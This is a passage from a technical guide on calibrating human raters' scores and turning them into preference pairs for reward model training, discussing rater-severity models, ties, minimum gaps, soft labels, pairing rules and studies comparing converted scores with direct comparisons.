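A single severity per rater doesn't describe Raters 1 and 2 in the running example very well. Rater 2 scores B1 two points lower than Rater 1 does, but A2 five points lower. Rater 2 is harsher on weak responses than on good ones, which spreads Rater 2's scores more widely.

Rossi, Gilula and Allenby (2001), in *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity*, developed a model for this problem in customer surveys. It gives each person a shift and a spread. Adapted to shared responses, the idea is:

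perceived quality = rater's shift + rater's spread × quality + noise

Thresholds shared by all raters then turn perceived quality into a score. The unit of quality is arbitrary, like the zero point, because doubling every quality and halving every spread changes nothing. The model therefore needs another constraint, such as an average spread of 1.

Rossi and colleagues tested their model on a satisfaction survey about advertising in the Yellow Pages. According to R Documentation's *Customer Satisfaction Data*, the survey contains 1,811 people's answers to ten questions on a 10-point scale. Correcting for scale use changed the correlations between questions considerably, and the corrected ratings tracked actual purchases more closely than the originals. The second result is more convincing because purchases are evidence from outside the survey. But each customer rated their own experience,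 so someone who was pleased with everything could look like a lenient rater. Teams that have several people score the same response can better separate a rater's leniency from the quality of what they rated.

The model also uses partial pooling, which works like the shrinkage in the previous section but happens during fitting. It assumes that the raters' shifts and spreads come from a common distribution and estimates that distribution's width.

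Teams can pool the responses' qualities in the same way, and this can change which response wins. With the variances from the running example, a response with one score 2 points above average gets an estimated quality of +1.46. A response with three scores averaging 1.8 points above gets +1.60 and ranks higher, because an average of three scores is less affected by chance. Pooling can mislead if the responses came from very different models, since it pulls estimates for the best model's responses down towards the overall average. Giving each model its own average avoids this.

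### How much data each model needs

The more a model estimates about each rater, the more scores it needs from that rater.

| Model | Estimated for each rater | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | One offset | 32 shared responses for a typical error of 0.25 points between two raters, if noise is 1 point |
| Rasch with common thresholds | One severity | In the German exam, 60 ratings gave an error of 0.30 logits and 204 gave 0.15 |
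| Rasch with separate thresholds | Severity and seven thresholds on an 8-point scale | Repeated use of every score by every rater |
| Shift and spread | Two values | About 100 responses of varied quality for a 10% error in spread, if noise is as large as the differences in quality |

Most projects can't estimate separate thresholds for each rater. Rater 1, for example, never scores below 6, so that rater's data provide almost no information about the lower thresholds. McCulloch and Rossi, who wrote software for fitting the shift-and-spread model, warn against using it when people have answered only a few questions. Partial pooling lowers the number of scores needed per rater, but the project still needs enough raters to estimate how much they differ (twelve is workable, three is too few).

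*Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) recommends having all raters score the same linking set when a project can get second scores on only some responses. Among designs of this kind, a common linking set gave the smallest errors, though they were still larger than when every response was scored twice. The earlier plan's middle option, with 24 prompts that all 12 raters score, follows this advice. Under the additive model, its error in the estimated gap between two raters would be about 0.14 points, compared with 0.10 for scoring everything twice. The same calculation gives 0.14 if the team spreads the extra scores evenly over all pairs of raters, so a common set may have little advantage when rotation is that even.

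A team can test whether a more complex model is worthwhile by holding out about 10% of its scores and checking which model predicts them best. If the additive model predicts them as well as the others, there is little reason to use a more complex one.

### Language models and people on one scale

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used Rasch models to compare language models with human raters. The data came from a public dataset in which 11,143 people judged 50,070 social media comments by answering ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Higher scores meant more hateful, so a severe rater here is one who is reluctant to call a comment hateful.

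The researchers put nine language models on the human scale by having them rate 70 comments that each had more than 200 human annotations. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from the human data and estimated only the models' severities and the thresholds. A reward model team could add new raters to an existing project in the same way, by having them score responses whose quality earlier raters have established.

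All nine models were less severe than the median person, so they labeled comments hateful more readily. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (a correlation of 0.52).

However, a single severity for each model was too simple. When the researchers added a separate adjustment for each combination of model and question, 30 of the 90 adjustments were statistically significant. The models were more likely than expected to label a comment as hate speech overall, but generally less likely to label it as dehumanizing people or calling for violence or genocide. A team whose raters score several criteria could look for the same pattern, since a rater may be strict about accuracy and lenient about tone.

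Severity also depended on the order of the questions and the target of the comment. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order, most models became more severe, and the change was significant for four of them. The largest change cut the odds of choosing the next more hateful answer by almost half. In a test on 5,990 comments, all nine models had a lower threshold for calling a comment hateful when it targeted Muslims, and most had a higher one when it targeted gay people.

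On a working scale, each higher answer should have a higher threshold than the last. For the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide, the models' thresholds were out of order, so some of the middle answers were never the most likely choice for any comment. The people who built the dataset had found the same problem in the human ratings and merged the five answers to the genocide question into two. The models still agreed well with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 on the violence question, so high agreement doesn't show that every point on a scale is useful.

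The study covers mostly English comments about one contentious subject, with one answer from each model per comment. It takes the human scale as the reference, so a model that differs from people isn't necessarily wrong. Still, ranking the comments by the models' ratings alone gave a correlation of 0.916 with the human ranking. People and models disagreed much more about where to set the cutoffs between ratings than about which comments were worse.

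### Comparing judgments across queries

Bradley-Terry scores lack a common scale across prompts. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) try to supply one for search results, where queries correspond to prompts and documents to responses.

A language model first judged the documents for each query in groups of ten, and the researchers converted its judgments into Bradley-Terry scores. The same model then checked each document against five yes-or-no criteria of increasing difficulty, from being on topic to treating the topic in depth. The calibration rests on item response theory, a family of models for exams that includes the Rasch model. Here the documents take the exam and the criteria are its questions:

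P(document meets criterion) = sigmoid(discrimination × (stretch × score + shift − difficulty))

The score is the document's Bradley-Terry score. Discrimination is how sharply a criterion separates good documents from bad ones. A criterion's discrimination and difficulty are the same for every query, but each query has its own shift and stretch. The criteria serve the same purpose as shared items do for human raters. If most documents for one query fail even the easy criteria, the shift for that query goes down.

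The stretch also mattered because it varied about threefold between queries. A gap of one Bradley-Terry point could therefore mean a much larger difference in relevance for one query than for another.

To test the result, 46 paid annotators graded 2,268 documents without seeing the scores. Calibration raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. The calibrated scores also ranked a useful document above one that wasn't useful 91.0% of the time, compared with 65.1% for the benchmark's existing labels. The second comparison is weaker evidence about calibration, because the existing labels have only two levels and about half of these pairs had the same label.

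The annotators' questions were designed to resemble the criteria, which probably helped the scores match the annotators' grades. The grades also measured whether a document seemed relevant, not whether it was correct. Cohere funded the work and sells two of the search systems evaluated, but the researchers have released their code and data for others to check.

Schmidt and colleagues suggest that a shared set of criteria could calibrate judgments of chatbot answers in the same way, but they haven't tested this. Such calibration wouldn't change any preference pair, because it keeps the order of answers within each prompt, but it could show whether the best answer to a prompt is actually good.

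### Rescaling from written explanations

None of these models can break Rater 1's tie between C1 and C2. A written explanation might, if Rater 1 says that C1 has a minor omission and C2 has none.

In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) had eight crowdworkers judge answers to questions about news articles. The workers chose one of four labels, from "complete" to "missing all", listed any missing sentences and explained their choice. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the article, the label, the explanation and a scoring rubric, and asked for a score from 0 to 100. A minor omission, for example, lowered the score by 5 to 30 points. The researchers did not rescale the two extreme labels because the explanations for them rarely had useful detail.

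Three experts applied the same rubric by hand to 145 of the judgments. The table shows how far each method's scores were from the experts' average.

| Method | All labels | "Missing minor" | "Missing major" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value for each label (100, 70, 30, 0) | 10.1 | 15.1 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4 without the rubric | 12.9 | 15.6 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4 with the rubric | 8.1 | 7.9 | 14.4 |
| Average of GPT-4's rubric scores for each label | 8.4 | 8.7 | 14.1 |

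Wadhwa and colleagues say that their method consistently has the lowest error, but the fixed values had a lower error for "missing major". In the last row, giving every judgment with the same label the same score was almost as accurate as scoring each explanation separately. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding better values for the four labels, and a few dozen explanations might be enough to do that.

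For preference pairs, the order of cases within a label matters more than the size of the error. GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation with the experts' scores of 0.45 within "missing minor" and 0.20 within "missing major". Counting the sentences that the worker had listed as missing gave slightly higher correlations, 0.49 and 0.35. The experts hardly agreed on how to order the "missing major" cases, so GPT-4 could not be expected to do well on them.

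Rescaling also barely changed agreement between the workers. The researchers see this as a strength because they wanted to preserve real differences of opinion. But it means that explanations mainly help to get finer scores from each rater, with little evidence here that they correct for severity. The experts read the workers' explanations but did not reassess the answers, so we can't tell from this test whether the new scores are closer to the answers' real quality.

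### When raters' scales can differ in any way

Every model in this section assumes something about how raters differ, and the assumption may be wrong. John Langford, a program chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, tried normalizing reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". Wang and Shah (2018) quote him in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* and ask how useful scores are without such an assumption. Many researchers believed that, in that case, only the order of each person's scores would be useful.

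The basic case has two items and two reviewers, and each reviewer scores one item. Each reviewer may use the scale in any way that gives a better item a higher score. Since neither reviewer has scored both items, the order of each reviewer's scores contains no information, and a method that uses only order has to guess at random which item is better.

Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule, such as choosing the item with the higher score, is guaranteed to beat the coin. But a partly random rule is. It chooses the higher-scoring item with a probability that starts at 50% and rises with the gap between the scores:

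probability = (1 + w) / 2, where for example w = gap / (1 + gap)

Suppose the first reviewer would give the better item a 3 and the worse one a 2, and the second reviewer, who is much more lenient, would give them an 8 and a 6. There are two ways to assign the items:

| Who scores the better item | Better item | Worse item | Chance of choosing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 3 | 6 | 12.5% |
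| Second reviewer | 8 | 2 | 92.9% |

If the assignment is random, the rule is right 52.7% of the time on average. Always choosing the higher score would be right exactly half the time, because the lenient reviewer's item would always win. The random rule improves on this because the better item wins by 6 points in one assignment and loses by only 3 in the other. This imbalance holds for any two reviewers, because the better item's leads in the two assignments (6 and −3 here) add up to the sum of the gaps that each reviewer would put between the items, and both gaps are positive.

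The result extends to more reviewers and more items. If many reviewers each score one of two items, comparing the average or median scores isn't guaranteed to beat a coin flip, but taking a majority vote of the random rule's answers is. Wang and Shah also show that, when ranking more than two items, using the scores can do better than using only their order, provided every true ranking is equally likely beforehand.

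The guarantee requires random assignment and reviewers who never give a better item the same score as a worse one, which people using an 8-point scale routinely do. The main proofs assume noiseless scores, although an appendix extends the basic result to noisy ones. Wang and Shah had careful work such as peer review in mind, and they warn that quick crowdsourced scores may not match how workers would rank the items.

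The random rule also loses accuracy when reviewers use the scale the same way. In a simulation of that case, it was right about 62% of the time, while choosing the higher score was always right. When one reviewer scored everything a full point higher, on items whose quality ranged from 0 to 1, the random rule was right about 55% of the time and choosing the higher score was right 50% of the time. Few teams would accept labels that are 55% accurate when they can avoid the problem by having one rater score both responses.

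## Turning scores into preference pairs

A rater's severity drops out of a preference pair when the same person scores both responses. In the additive model from the previous section, subtracting one rater's score for B from the same rater's score for A gives:

(quality of A + offset + noise in A) − (quality of B + offset + noise in B) = (quality of A − quality of B) + (noise in A − noise in B)

The offset is gone, so a harsh rater and a lenient one can produce the same pair. How much of the scale each rater uses doesn't matter either if the team only wants to know which response won, because any strictly increasing rescaling keeps the order.

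Subtraction removes only the bias that applies equally to both responses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that each rater adds a personal bias b to a response's reward r, and prefers A if r(A) + b(A) is larger than r(B) + b(B). A rater's severity cancels because it affects both responses equally, but a liking for bullet points doesn't cancel if only one response has them. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the exact probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers A. On this account, the randomness in the formula comes from the rater biases that correcting for severity can't remove.

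Calibration still matters when different raters scored the two responses, when the team averages several raters' scores, and when the team wants to record how much better one response was than the other.

### The cost of mixing raters

Suppose response A is truly 2 points better than response B, the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, and so does severity across raters. If one rater scores both responses, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or 1.41 points, and the scores put B ahead 7.9% of the time. If two different raters score them, the variation in severity raises the standard deviation to √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 2 points, and the error rate to 15.9%.

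| True gap | One rater scores both | Two raters, no calibration | Two raters, calibrated on nine shared items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24.0% | 30.9% | 25.1% |
| 2 points | 7.9% | 15.9% | 9.0% |
| 3 points | 1.7% | 6.7% | 2.2% |

Nine shared items recover most of the lost accuracy, but one would recover none, because the estimated gap in severity would have a typical error of 1.41 points, as large as the typical gap. These figures assume normally distributed noise and unrounded scores.

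Real raters can differ much more than this. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024), people from 75 countries rated responses from 21 language models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. In 40 cases, two or more participants rated an identical response to the same prompt, and their highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average. Three people who wrote "Hello" and received the same greeting gave it 1, 24 and 100. In 44 cases, one participant rated identical responses, and the average difference was only 5.8 points.

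The contrast somewhat overstates the effect of severity. The 35.4 points include real differences of opinion, and a few responses had as many as eight raters, which widens the range. The contrast is still a good reason to avoid building pairs from different raters' scores.

Differences in rater severity matter less when many scores are averaged. Kirk and colleagues found that raw and normalised scores ranked the 21 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 1.0. But they had tens of thousands of ratings, while a typical preference pair depends on two or three scores per response.

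### Three ways to build a pair

AI companies publish little about how they convert scores into pairs. Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and says that as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

A team with several scores per response has to choose which one to convert. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI's contractors rated critiques of code from 1 to 7 on several features, including comprehensiveness, and also gave an overall rating. Longer critiques tended to get higher comprehensiveness ratings but were also more likely to report nonexistent bugs. Pairs made from comprehensiveness alone would therefore have favored length and some false alarms. The overall rating is a safer choice because OpenAI told contractors to favor critiques that were accurate and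 concise as well as comprehensive.

The simplest method takes each rater's own difference and then holds a vote:

1. Find the raters who scored both responses.
2. Subtract each rater's score for B from the same rater's score for A.
3. Count a positive difference as a vote for A, a negative one as a vote for B, and zero as a tie.
4. Label the response with more votes as the winner, or keep the shares as a soft label.

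This needs no calibration. It even works for raters whose scales have nothing in common, as long as each of them scores both responses.

A team can also compare averages:

1. Put the raters' scores on a common scale, for example with z-scores.
2. Average the scores for each response.
3. Subtract one average from the other, and label the higher response as the winner.

Rater severity also cancels here if the same raters scored both responses. Differences in how much of the scale raters use don't cancel, because a rater who leaves wide gaps between their scores has more influence on the average.

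The third method uses a statistical model:

1. Fit one of the models from the previous section to all the project's scores.
2. Take the estimated quality of each response, and the standard error of the difference between them.
3. Divide the difference by its standard error, and use the normal curve to turn the result into a probability that A is better.

If the errors are normally distributed, an estimated quality difference of 1 point with a standard error of 0.8 means a probability of about 89% that the higher-scored response is better. Modelled quality estimates are most useful when the responses have different raters or different numbers of scores.

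Voting discards a lot of information when there are few raters. In the 12-rater plan, two raters score each prompt. With a true gap of 2 points and noise of 1 point, both prefer the better response 84.9% of the time, both prefer the worse one 0.6% of the time, and they split the other 14.5%. Settling the splits by coin toss would give an error rate of 7.9%, no better than a single rater. Averaging the same scores picks the wrong response only 2.3% of the time, because a rater who prefers A by 4 points outweighs one who prefers B by 1. This weighting helps only if a point means roughly the same to both raters.

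Majority votes can also form a cycle. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce this cycle because it gives each response a single reward, so its best fit gives all three the same reward. Pairs built from average scores or modelled qualities never form cycles, because those methods also give each response one number.

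### Prompt C

In the running example, counting votes and comparing averages give the same result on prompts A and B but different results on prompt C.

| Pair | Vote | Lead in raw averages | Lead in averaged z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 over A2 | 3–0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| B1 over B2 | 3–0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| C1 over C2 | 1–1, with one tie | 0 | 0.04 |

C1's lead of 0.04 comes entirely from the rescaling, which turns Rater 2's one-point preference for C2 into 0.64 and Rater 3's one-point preference for C1 into 0.74.

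These values depend on the raters' scores for other prompts, so a score for an answer to prompt A can change which answer to prompt C wins. If Rater 2 had given A2 a 3 instead of a 1, that rater's standard deviation would have fallen from 1.57 to 1.26. Rater 2's one-point preference for C2 would then have counted for 0.79, and C2 would have won by 0.02.

A script that always picks the higher average would label C1 the winner, and the reward model would treat that label exactly like A1's clear win over A2. Calculating with z-scores almost always breaks exact ties, so the script wouldn't report one. A team should look for ties in the raw scores before calibrating. It can then leave out a pair like this one, keep it as a tie or ask another rater.

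### Ties

Ties are common even when one person does the scoring. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) reports on a machine learning conference whose reviewers scored papers for quality, novelty, impact and clarity. On each criterion, more than 30% of the 26,106 pairs of papers scored by the same reviewer were ties. Ties were about a tenth more common among the top papers. Reward model teams may well see more ties too as their models improve and most responses become good.

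The HelpSteer2 helpfulness scores suggest a similar rate, with about 27% of tasks tied.

Dropping ties is simple, but a team that drops 30% of its pairs has paid for scores it won't use. Picking a winner at random keeps the pair but adds a label with no information. It is better to break ties with a second score, such as correctness, chosen before the team looks at the data, or to ask a rater to compare the two responses directly. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reports that direct comparison often produces fewer errors than converting scores.

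The team can also keep the tie as an outcome. Kirk and colleagues turned PRISM's ratings into wins and losses to rank the models, and counted each tie as one win for each model. In training data, a tied pair would then appear twice and have twice the weight of a decided one. Giving each copy half the usual weight fixes this.

### Minimum gaps

Small differences between scores are often noise, so some teams set a minimum gap and treat anything smaller as a tie. This makes the remaining labels more accurate but leaves fewer of them. The table shows the effect on 1,000 pairs when one rater scores both responses, assuming that the true quality of responses to a prompt and the noise in the scores each have a standard deviation of 1 point.

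| Minimum gap | Pairs left | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 750 | 250 | 25.0% |
| 1 point | 617 | 522 | 95 | 15.4% |
| 2 points | 317 | 292 | 25 | 7.9% |
| 3 points | 134 | 129 | 4 | 3.3% |

A minimum gap of 2 points removes nine tenths of the errors and about three fifths of the correct labels. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how sensitive the reward model is to noisy labels, which a team can test by training with and without the filter.

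A fixed minimum gap removes the pairs with close scores. During reinforcement learning, however, the reward model has to score many responses of similar quality, because they all come from one model. In PRISM, the first turn of a conversation showed responses from different models, and later turns showed two responses from the same model. Kirk and colleagues report that scores were closer together in the later turns, so a fixed minimum gap would remove more of the same-model pairs.

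Setting a minimum score gap also makes raters' different ranges matter again. In the running example, each of the three raters scored both responses to all three prompts, which gives nine same-rater differences. A minimum gap of 2 points keeps only two, both from Rater 2, who uses more of the scale than the others. Rater 1 clearly preferred A1 and B1 but never scores below 6, so none of that rater's preferences would be kept. Requiring a gap of one standard deviation of the rater's own scores would keep four differences, two from Rater 1 and two from Rater 2.

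For PRISM's 100-point slider, Kirk and colleagues recommend a minimum gap of 5 to 10 points between scores. They based this on the 44 cases in which a participant rated identical responses. The scores differed by 1 point or less in half of these cases and by less than about 6 points in three quarters. With a threshold of 5, about 20% of comparisons between models were ties. Changing the threshold hardly affected the top and bottom of the model ranking but moved models in the middle.

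The recommended threshold may be too low for other uses. In 41 of the 44 cases, two models had given the same answer to the same prompt, so the participant could see both copies at once. These cases measure how precisely people can put a slider in the same place twice, and people may be much less consistent a week later. A different set of 44 inconsistent cases, which Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM, also suggests that the threshold may be too low. All of them had gaps of at least 15 points, so a threshold of 10 wouldn't have caught any.

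### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the vote as a fraction. If ties count as half a vote each way:

soft label for A = (votes for A + half the ties) / number of raters

A1 gets a soft label of 1.0 against A2, and C1 gets (1 + 0.5)/3, or 0.5, against C2. The treatment of ties affects the result. If a fourth rater preferred C1, C1's label would be 2.5/4, or 0.63, with the tie counted as half a win, but 2/3, or 0.67, with the tie left out.

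With so few raters, the fraction is a rough estimate. If two thirds of all possible raters would prefer A, three randomly chosen raters will all prefer A about 30% of the time, and the label will then be 1.0 instead of 0.67. Adding one imaginary vote for each side can reduce this error, since a 3–0 result then becomes 4/5, or 0.8.

A soft label can mean either the share of people who would prefer A or the probability that A is better on average. The method based on modelled quality produces the second. If 60% of users prefer A, hiring more raters leaves the share near 0.6 but moves the probability that A is the majority's choice toward 1. A dataset should use only one meaning. The share fits the Bradley-Terry model better, at least as Sun and colleagues interpret it, because their formula gives the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers A.

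*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses soft labels to represent disagreement between people. It converts individual annotators' helpfulness ratings from HelpSteer2 into votes. Each pair had 3.5 annotators on average, and the majority's share of the votes averaged 74%. A conventional dataset would have recorded every pair as an outright win.

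They did the same for PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten reward models had scored each response. Each model counted as one vote for the response it scored higher. The models' scores don't share a common scale, but this doesn't affect the votes, because each vote compares two scores from the same model.

Halpern and colleagues then trained groups of up to eight reward models, with each new model learning from the errors of the earlier ones. They wanted the share of models preferring a response to match the share of annotators who preferred it. On held-out prompts, groups of two to four models matched the annotators' votes better than any single reward model could if it always picked one winner with certainty.

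That baseline is easy to beat, because predicting 50% already has a lower squared error than picking the majority's choice outright on any pair where the majority's share is below 75%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model also gives probabilities, so a fairer test would compare the group with a single model that predicts the vote shares. The conversion is useful either way, and it needs only the individual ratings, which teams lose if they save just the averages.

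### Gap size as preference strength

A pair can also record the gap between the two scores, which developers can use in training to give clear wins more weight. Calibration matters most for this use. On prompt A, Rater 1 preferred A1 by 1 point and Rater 2 preferred it by 3. In z-scores the gaps are 1.34 and 1.91, so most of the apparent difference came from how the two raters use the scale.

The strength of a preference depends on where the two scores fall on the scale as well as the gap between them. On the 8-point scale suggested earlier, a response scored 4 could mislead the user and one scored 5 is safe to use, while responses scored 7 and 8 are both correct, complete and clear, so a preference for a 5 over a 4 is arguably stronger than one for an 8 over a 7. A team could mark a pair as a strong preference whenever one response scores 4 or below and the other scores 5 or above.

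Large gaps in scores also tend to be larger than the true gaps in quality. If noise is as large as the real differences in quality, as in the table of minimum gaps, a 3-point gap in one rater's scores corresponds to a true gap of 1.5 points on average. Averaging several raters' scores reduces this effect.

There is some evidence that the sizes of the gaps between scores contain information that their order alone doesn't. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, used the preferences in PRISM to fine-tune two versions of a language model. One learned from everyone's preferences together, and the other also adapted to each person. Two years after the original study, 530 of its participants talked to both versions and two other models, then ranked and rated all four.

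Participants' first choices in the rankings did not differ significantly between the two fine-tuned versions. Their ratings put the personalised one ahead by 1.46 points out of 100, which was just significant after correction for multiple tests. A ranking could easily miss an advantage that small. But ratings and rankings differ in more than precision, since a participant's ratings and ranking put the same model first only 68.8% of the time.

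For most projects, the scores can probably support only a distinction between slight and clear preferences. Recording a strength of 1.34 suggests a precision that two or three raters can't provide.

### Which responses to pair

When a prompt has more than two responses, the team has to decide which pairs to use. Suppose a rater gives four responses scores of 7, 5, 5 and 2. Using every pair produces six comparisons, one of them a tie. Pairing the best with the worst produces one, the 7 against the 2. A third option is to pair the best response with a randomly chosen lower one, so the 7 could be paired with either 5 or the 2. Lambert notes that UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses scored by GPT-4, and later datasets derived from it use this third method.

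The rules produce labels of different quality. The error rates below use the same assumptions as the table of minimum gaps, with one rater scoring four responses. The last two rates are approximate.

| Rule | Pairs per prompt | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 6 | 25% |
| Best against a random lower response | 1 | 21% |
| Best against worst | 1 | 11% |

Pairing the best response with the worst gives the most accurate labels for the same reason that a large minimum gap does, and it has the same drawback. The reward model trains only on easy comparisons and may learn to spot obvious failures without learning to tell a good response from a very good one. Pairing the best response with a random lower one gives a mix of easy and hard pairs, with only slightly fewer label errors than using all pairs. But the top response is then the winner in every pair, so the model never trains on a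 comparison between two mediocre responses. If one language model usually writes the top response, the reward model could learn that model's style instead of what makes a response good.

Using all pairs makes the most of the scores. With four scored responses, each one appears in three comparisons. Sun and colleagues point out that in a typical preference dataset, each response appears in just one. That is far too few to estimate a separate strength for every response, as the ranking website Chatbot Arena does for 130 language models using 1.7 million comparisons. Reward models can still work with so few because they predict a reward from the text, so what they learn from one response carries over to similar ones.

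The six pairs formed from four scores aren't independent, because they contain only four separate judgments. If the rater misreads one response and scores it too high, the error affects all three of its pairs. And if A scores higher than B, and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C, so the third pair adds no information about the order. Three separate side-by-side comparisons could have contradicted one another, which would have shown that the rater was unsure.

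A team should put all the pairs from one prompt into either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the test data will include responses the model was trained on. The team should calculate error margins from the number of prompts, not the number of pairs. Prompts with many responses also need less weight per pair, because a prompt with nine responses yields 36 pairs and would otherwise count six times as much as a prompt with four responses, which yields 6.

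### Pairs from different prompts

Absolute scores also allow pairs that side-by-side comparisons rarely provide, such as a good answer to one prompt paired with a bad answer to another. In the 12-rater plan, each rater scores 400 responses in the main work. That makes 79,800 possible pairs per rater, of which only 600 are between responses to the same prompt.

Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt. The reward model takes any prompt and response as its input, so the two prompts don't have to match mathematically, and they argue on theoretical grounds that comparisons across prompts are better. Such comparisons could also solve a problem from the first section, where adding a constant to every reward for one prompt changed none of the predicted preferences. With cross-prompt comparisons in the data, that constant is no longer arbitrary,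 and the rewards can show that the best answer to one prompt is worse than the worst answer to another.

Human raters may adjust their standards to the prompt, which makes their scores hard to compare across prompts. Severity still cancels if one rater scored both responses, but that rater may give a 7 to a flawed proof because the problem was hard, and a 6 to a correct but wordy recipe because the request was easy. Prompts also differ in how well models can answer them. All three raters scored B1 above C1, perhaps only because prompt B was easier. A reward model trained on that pair could learn to give high rewards to any response to prompts like B.

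That wouldn't help in reinforcement learning, where the language model has to answer the prompt it gets and the reward model has to identify the best answer to that prompt. Sun and colleagues themselves argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. For reinforcement learning, the order within each prompt is enough.

Pairs from the same prompt are therefore safer for most of the training data. Cross-prompt pairs make sense if the team needs to compare rewards across prompts, for instance to find the prompts its model answers badly. In that case, the team should take both scores from the same rater and use only large gaps, such as an 8 against a 2, because these are less likely to be due to differences in prompt difficulty.

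## Do converted preferences agree with direct comparisons?

Converting scores into preferences assumes that a rater who scored response A above response B would also pick A when shown both together. Several studies have collected scores and direct preferences for the same responses. In one, the two kinds of label matched in about 40% of pairs, while figures from another imply a match of up to 80%. Much of that difference comes from ties and from who judged the responses.

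### The 40.6% result

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) ran an early test on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a weak model by current standards. They hired two separate groups of 13 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. One group scored each response on its own from 1 to 7. The other compared the two responses in each pair and could answer "equal". Four workers judged every item, and the researchers combined three of these judgments into a single label.

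They then converted the scores into preferences and set them against the direct ones:

| Converted from scores | Direct: equal | Direct: response 1 | Direct: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Response 1 | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Response 2 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The converted and direct preference labels match in 40.6% of pairs (13.3% + 13.1% + 14.2%). With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, they matched in 42% of 42,000 comparisons.

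In most mismatches, one label is a tie and the other has a winner. This happens in 45.0% of pairs, while the two labels have opposite winners in only 14.2%. When both labels have a winner, they agree 66% of the time, with a margin of error of six or seven percentage points because the figure is based on about 208 pairs.

Chance would produce a match in about 33% of all pairs, given how often each label occurs, and in 50% of the pairs where both labels name a winner. The corresponding kappas are about 0.11 and 0.32, which indicate some agreement beyond chance, but not much.

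Some of the ties may come from rounding. When the researchers measured agreement between workers, they averaged three scores and rounded the result to a whole number. If they also converted these rounded averages into preferences, responses averaging 5.67 and 6.33 would have tied at 6. Ties made up 40.8% of the converted pairs, which suggests the researchers used rounded averages, because unrounded ones would tie much less often.

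### Different methods or different workers

One group scored and another compared, so the mismatch reflects both the difference in method and ordinary disagreement between people. The paper also measures disagreement among people who all made direct comparisons. A fourth worker's answer agreed with the combined label of the other three 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one of the two was a tie. By the same rule, the converted labels in the table above agreed with the direct ones 63.1% of the time (40.6% + 45.0%/2), which is about as often as the fourth worker agreed with the other three.

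That comparison somewhat favors the scores, because each converted label drew on three workers and the benchmark on one. The half-point rule is also lenient, since the converted labels would get about 56% by chance. Still, the comparison suggests that the 40.6% reflects crowd workers' difficulty in telling these responses apart by either method more than a flaw in conversion.

A smaller experiment in the appendix supports this. Bansal and colleagues also collected 1-to-7 scores with both responses shown together. Preferences converted from these scores differed from those converted from the separate scores in 58% of 500 pairs, so the two sets of absolute scores disagreed about as often as scores and comparisons did. The researchers think annotators attend to different qualities when they see two responses at once. Inconsistent scoring would produce the same result, and only repeating the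 original scoring with new workers could have separated the two explanations.

Recalculating the human result with different sets of three workers gave a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. But every set came from the same four workers per item, so this doesn't show what the result would have been with a different workforce.

Pairs whose converted and direct labels matched had larger score gaps than pairs whose labels didn't, as one would expect if close calls cause much of the disagreement. The workers' explanations are harder to interpret. In one example, workers who compared the responses liked one for its density and found the other dull, while workers who scored them marked the dense response down. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with scorers favoring dense responses, so it is unclear what each method rewards.

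### The evaluation method changed the winner

The same study shows why teams should be careful how they test the result. The researchers trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons. GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied both kinds of feedback because there was too little human data. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 responses, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then compared the selected responses with responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

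When people compared responses directly, a randomly chosen Alpaca response won 33.9% of the time. The score-trained model's picks won 39.2% and the comparison-trained model's picks 45.1%. When people scored the responses instead, the comparison-trained model lost its lead:

| Reward model trained on | Gain over a random pick, judged by comparison | Gain, judged by scores |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
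| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

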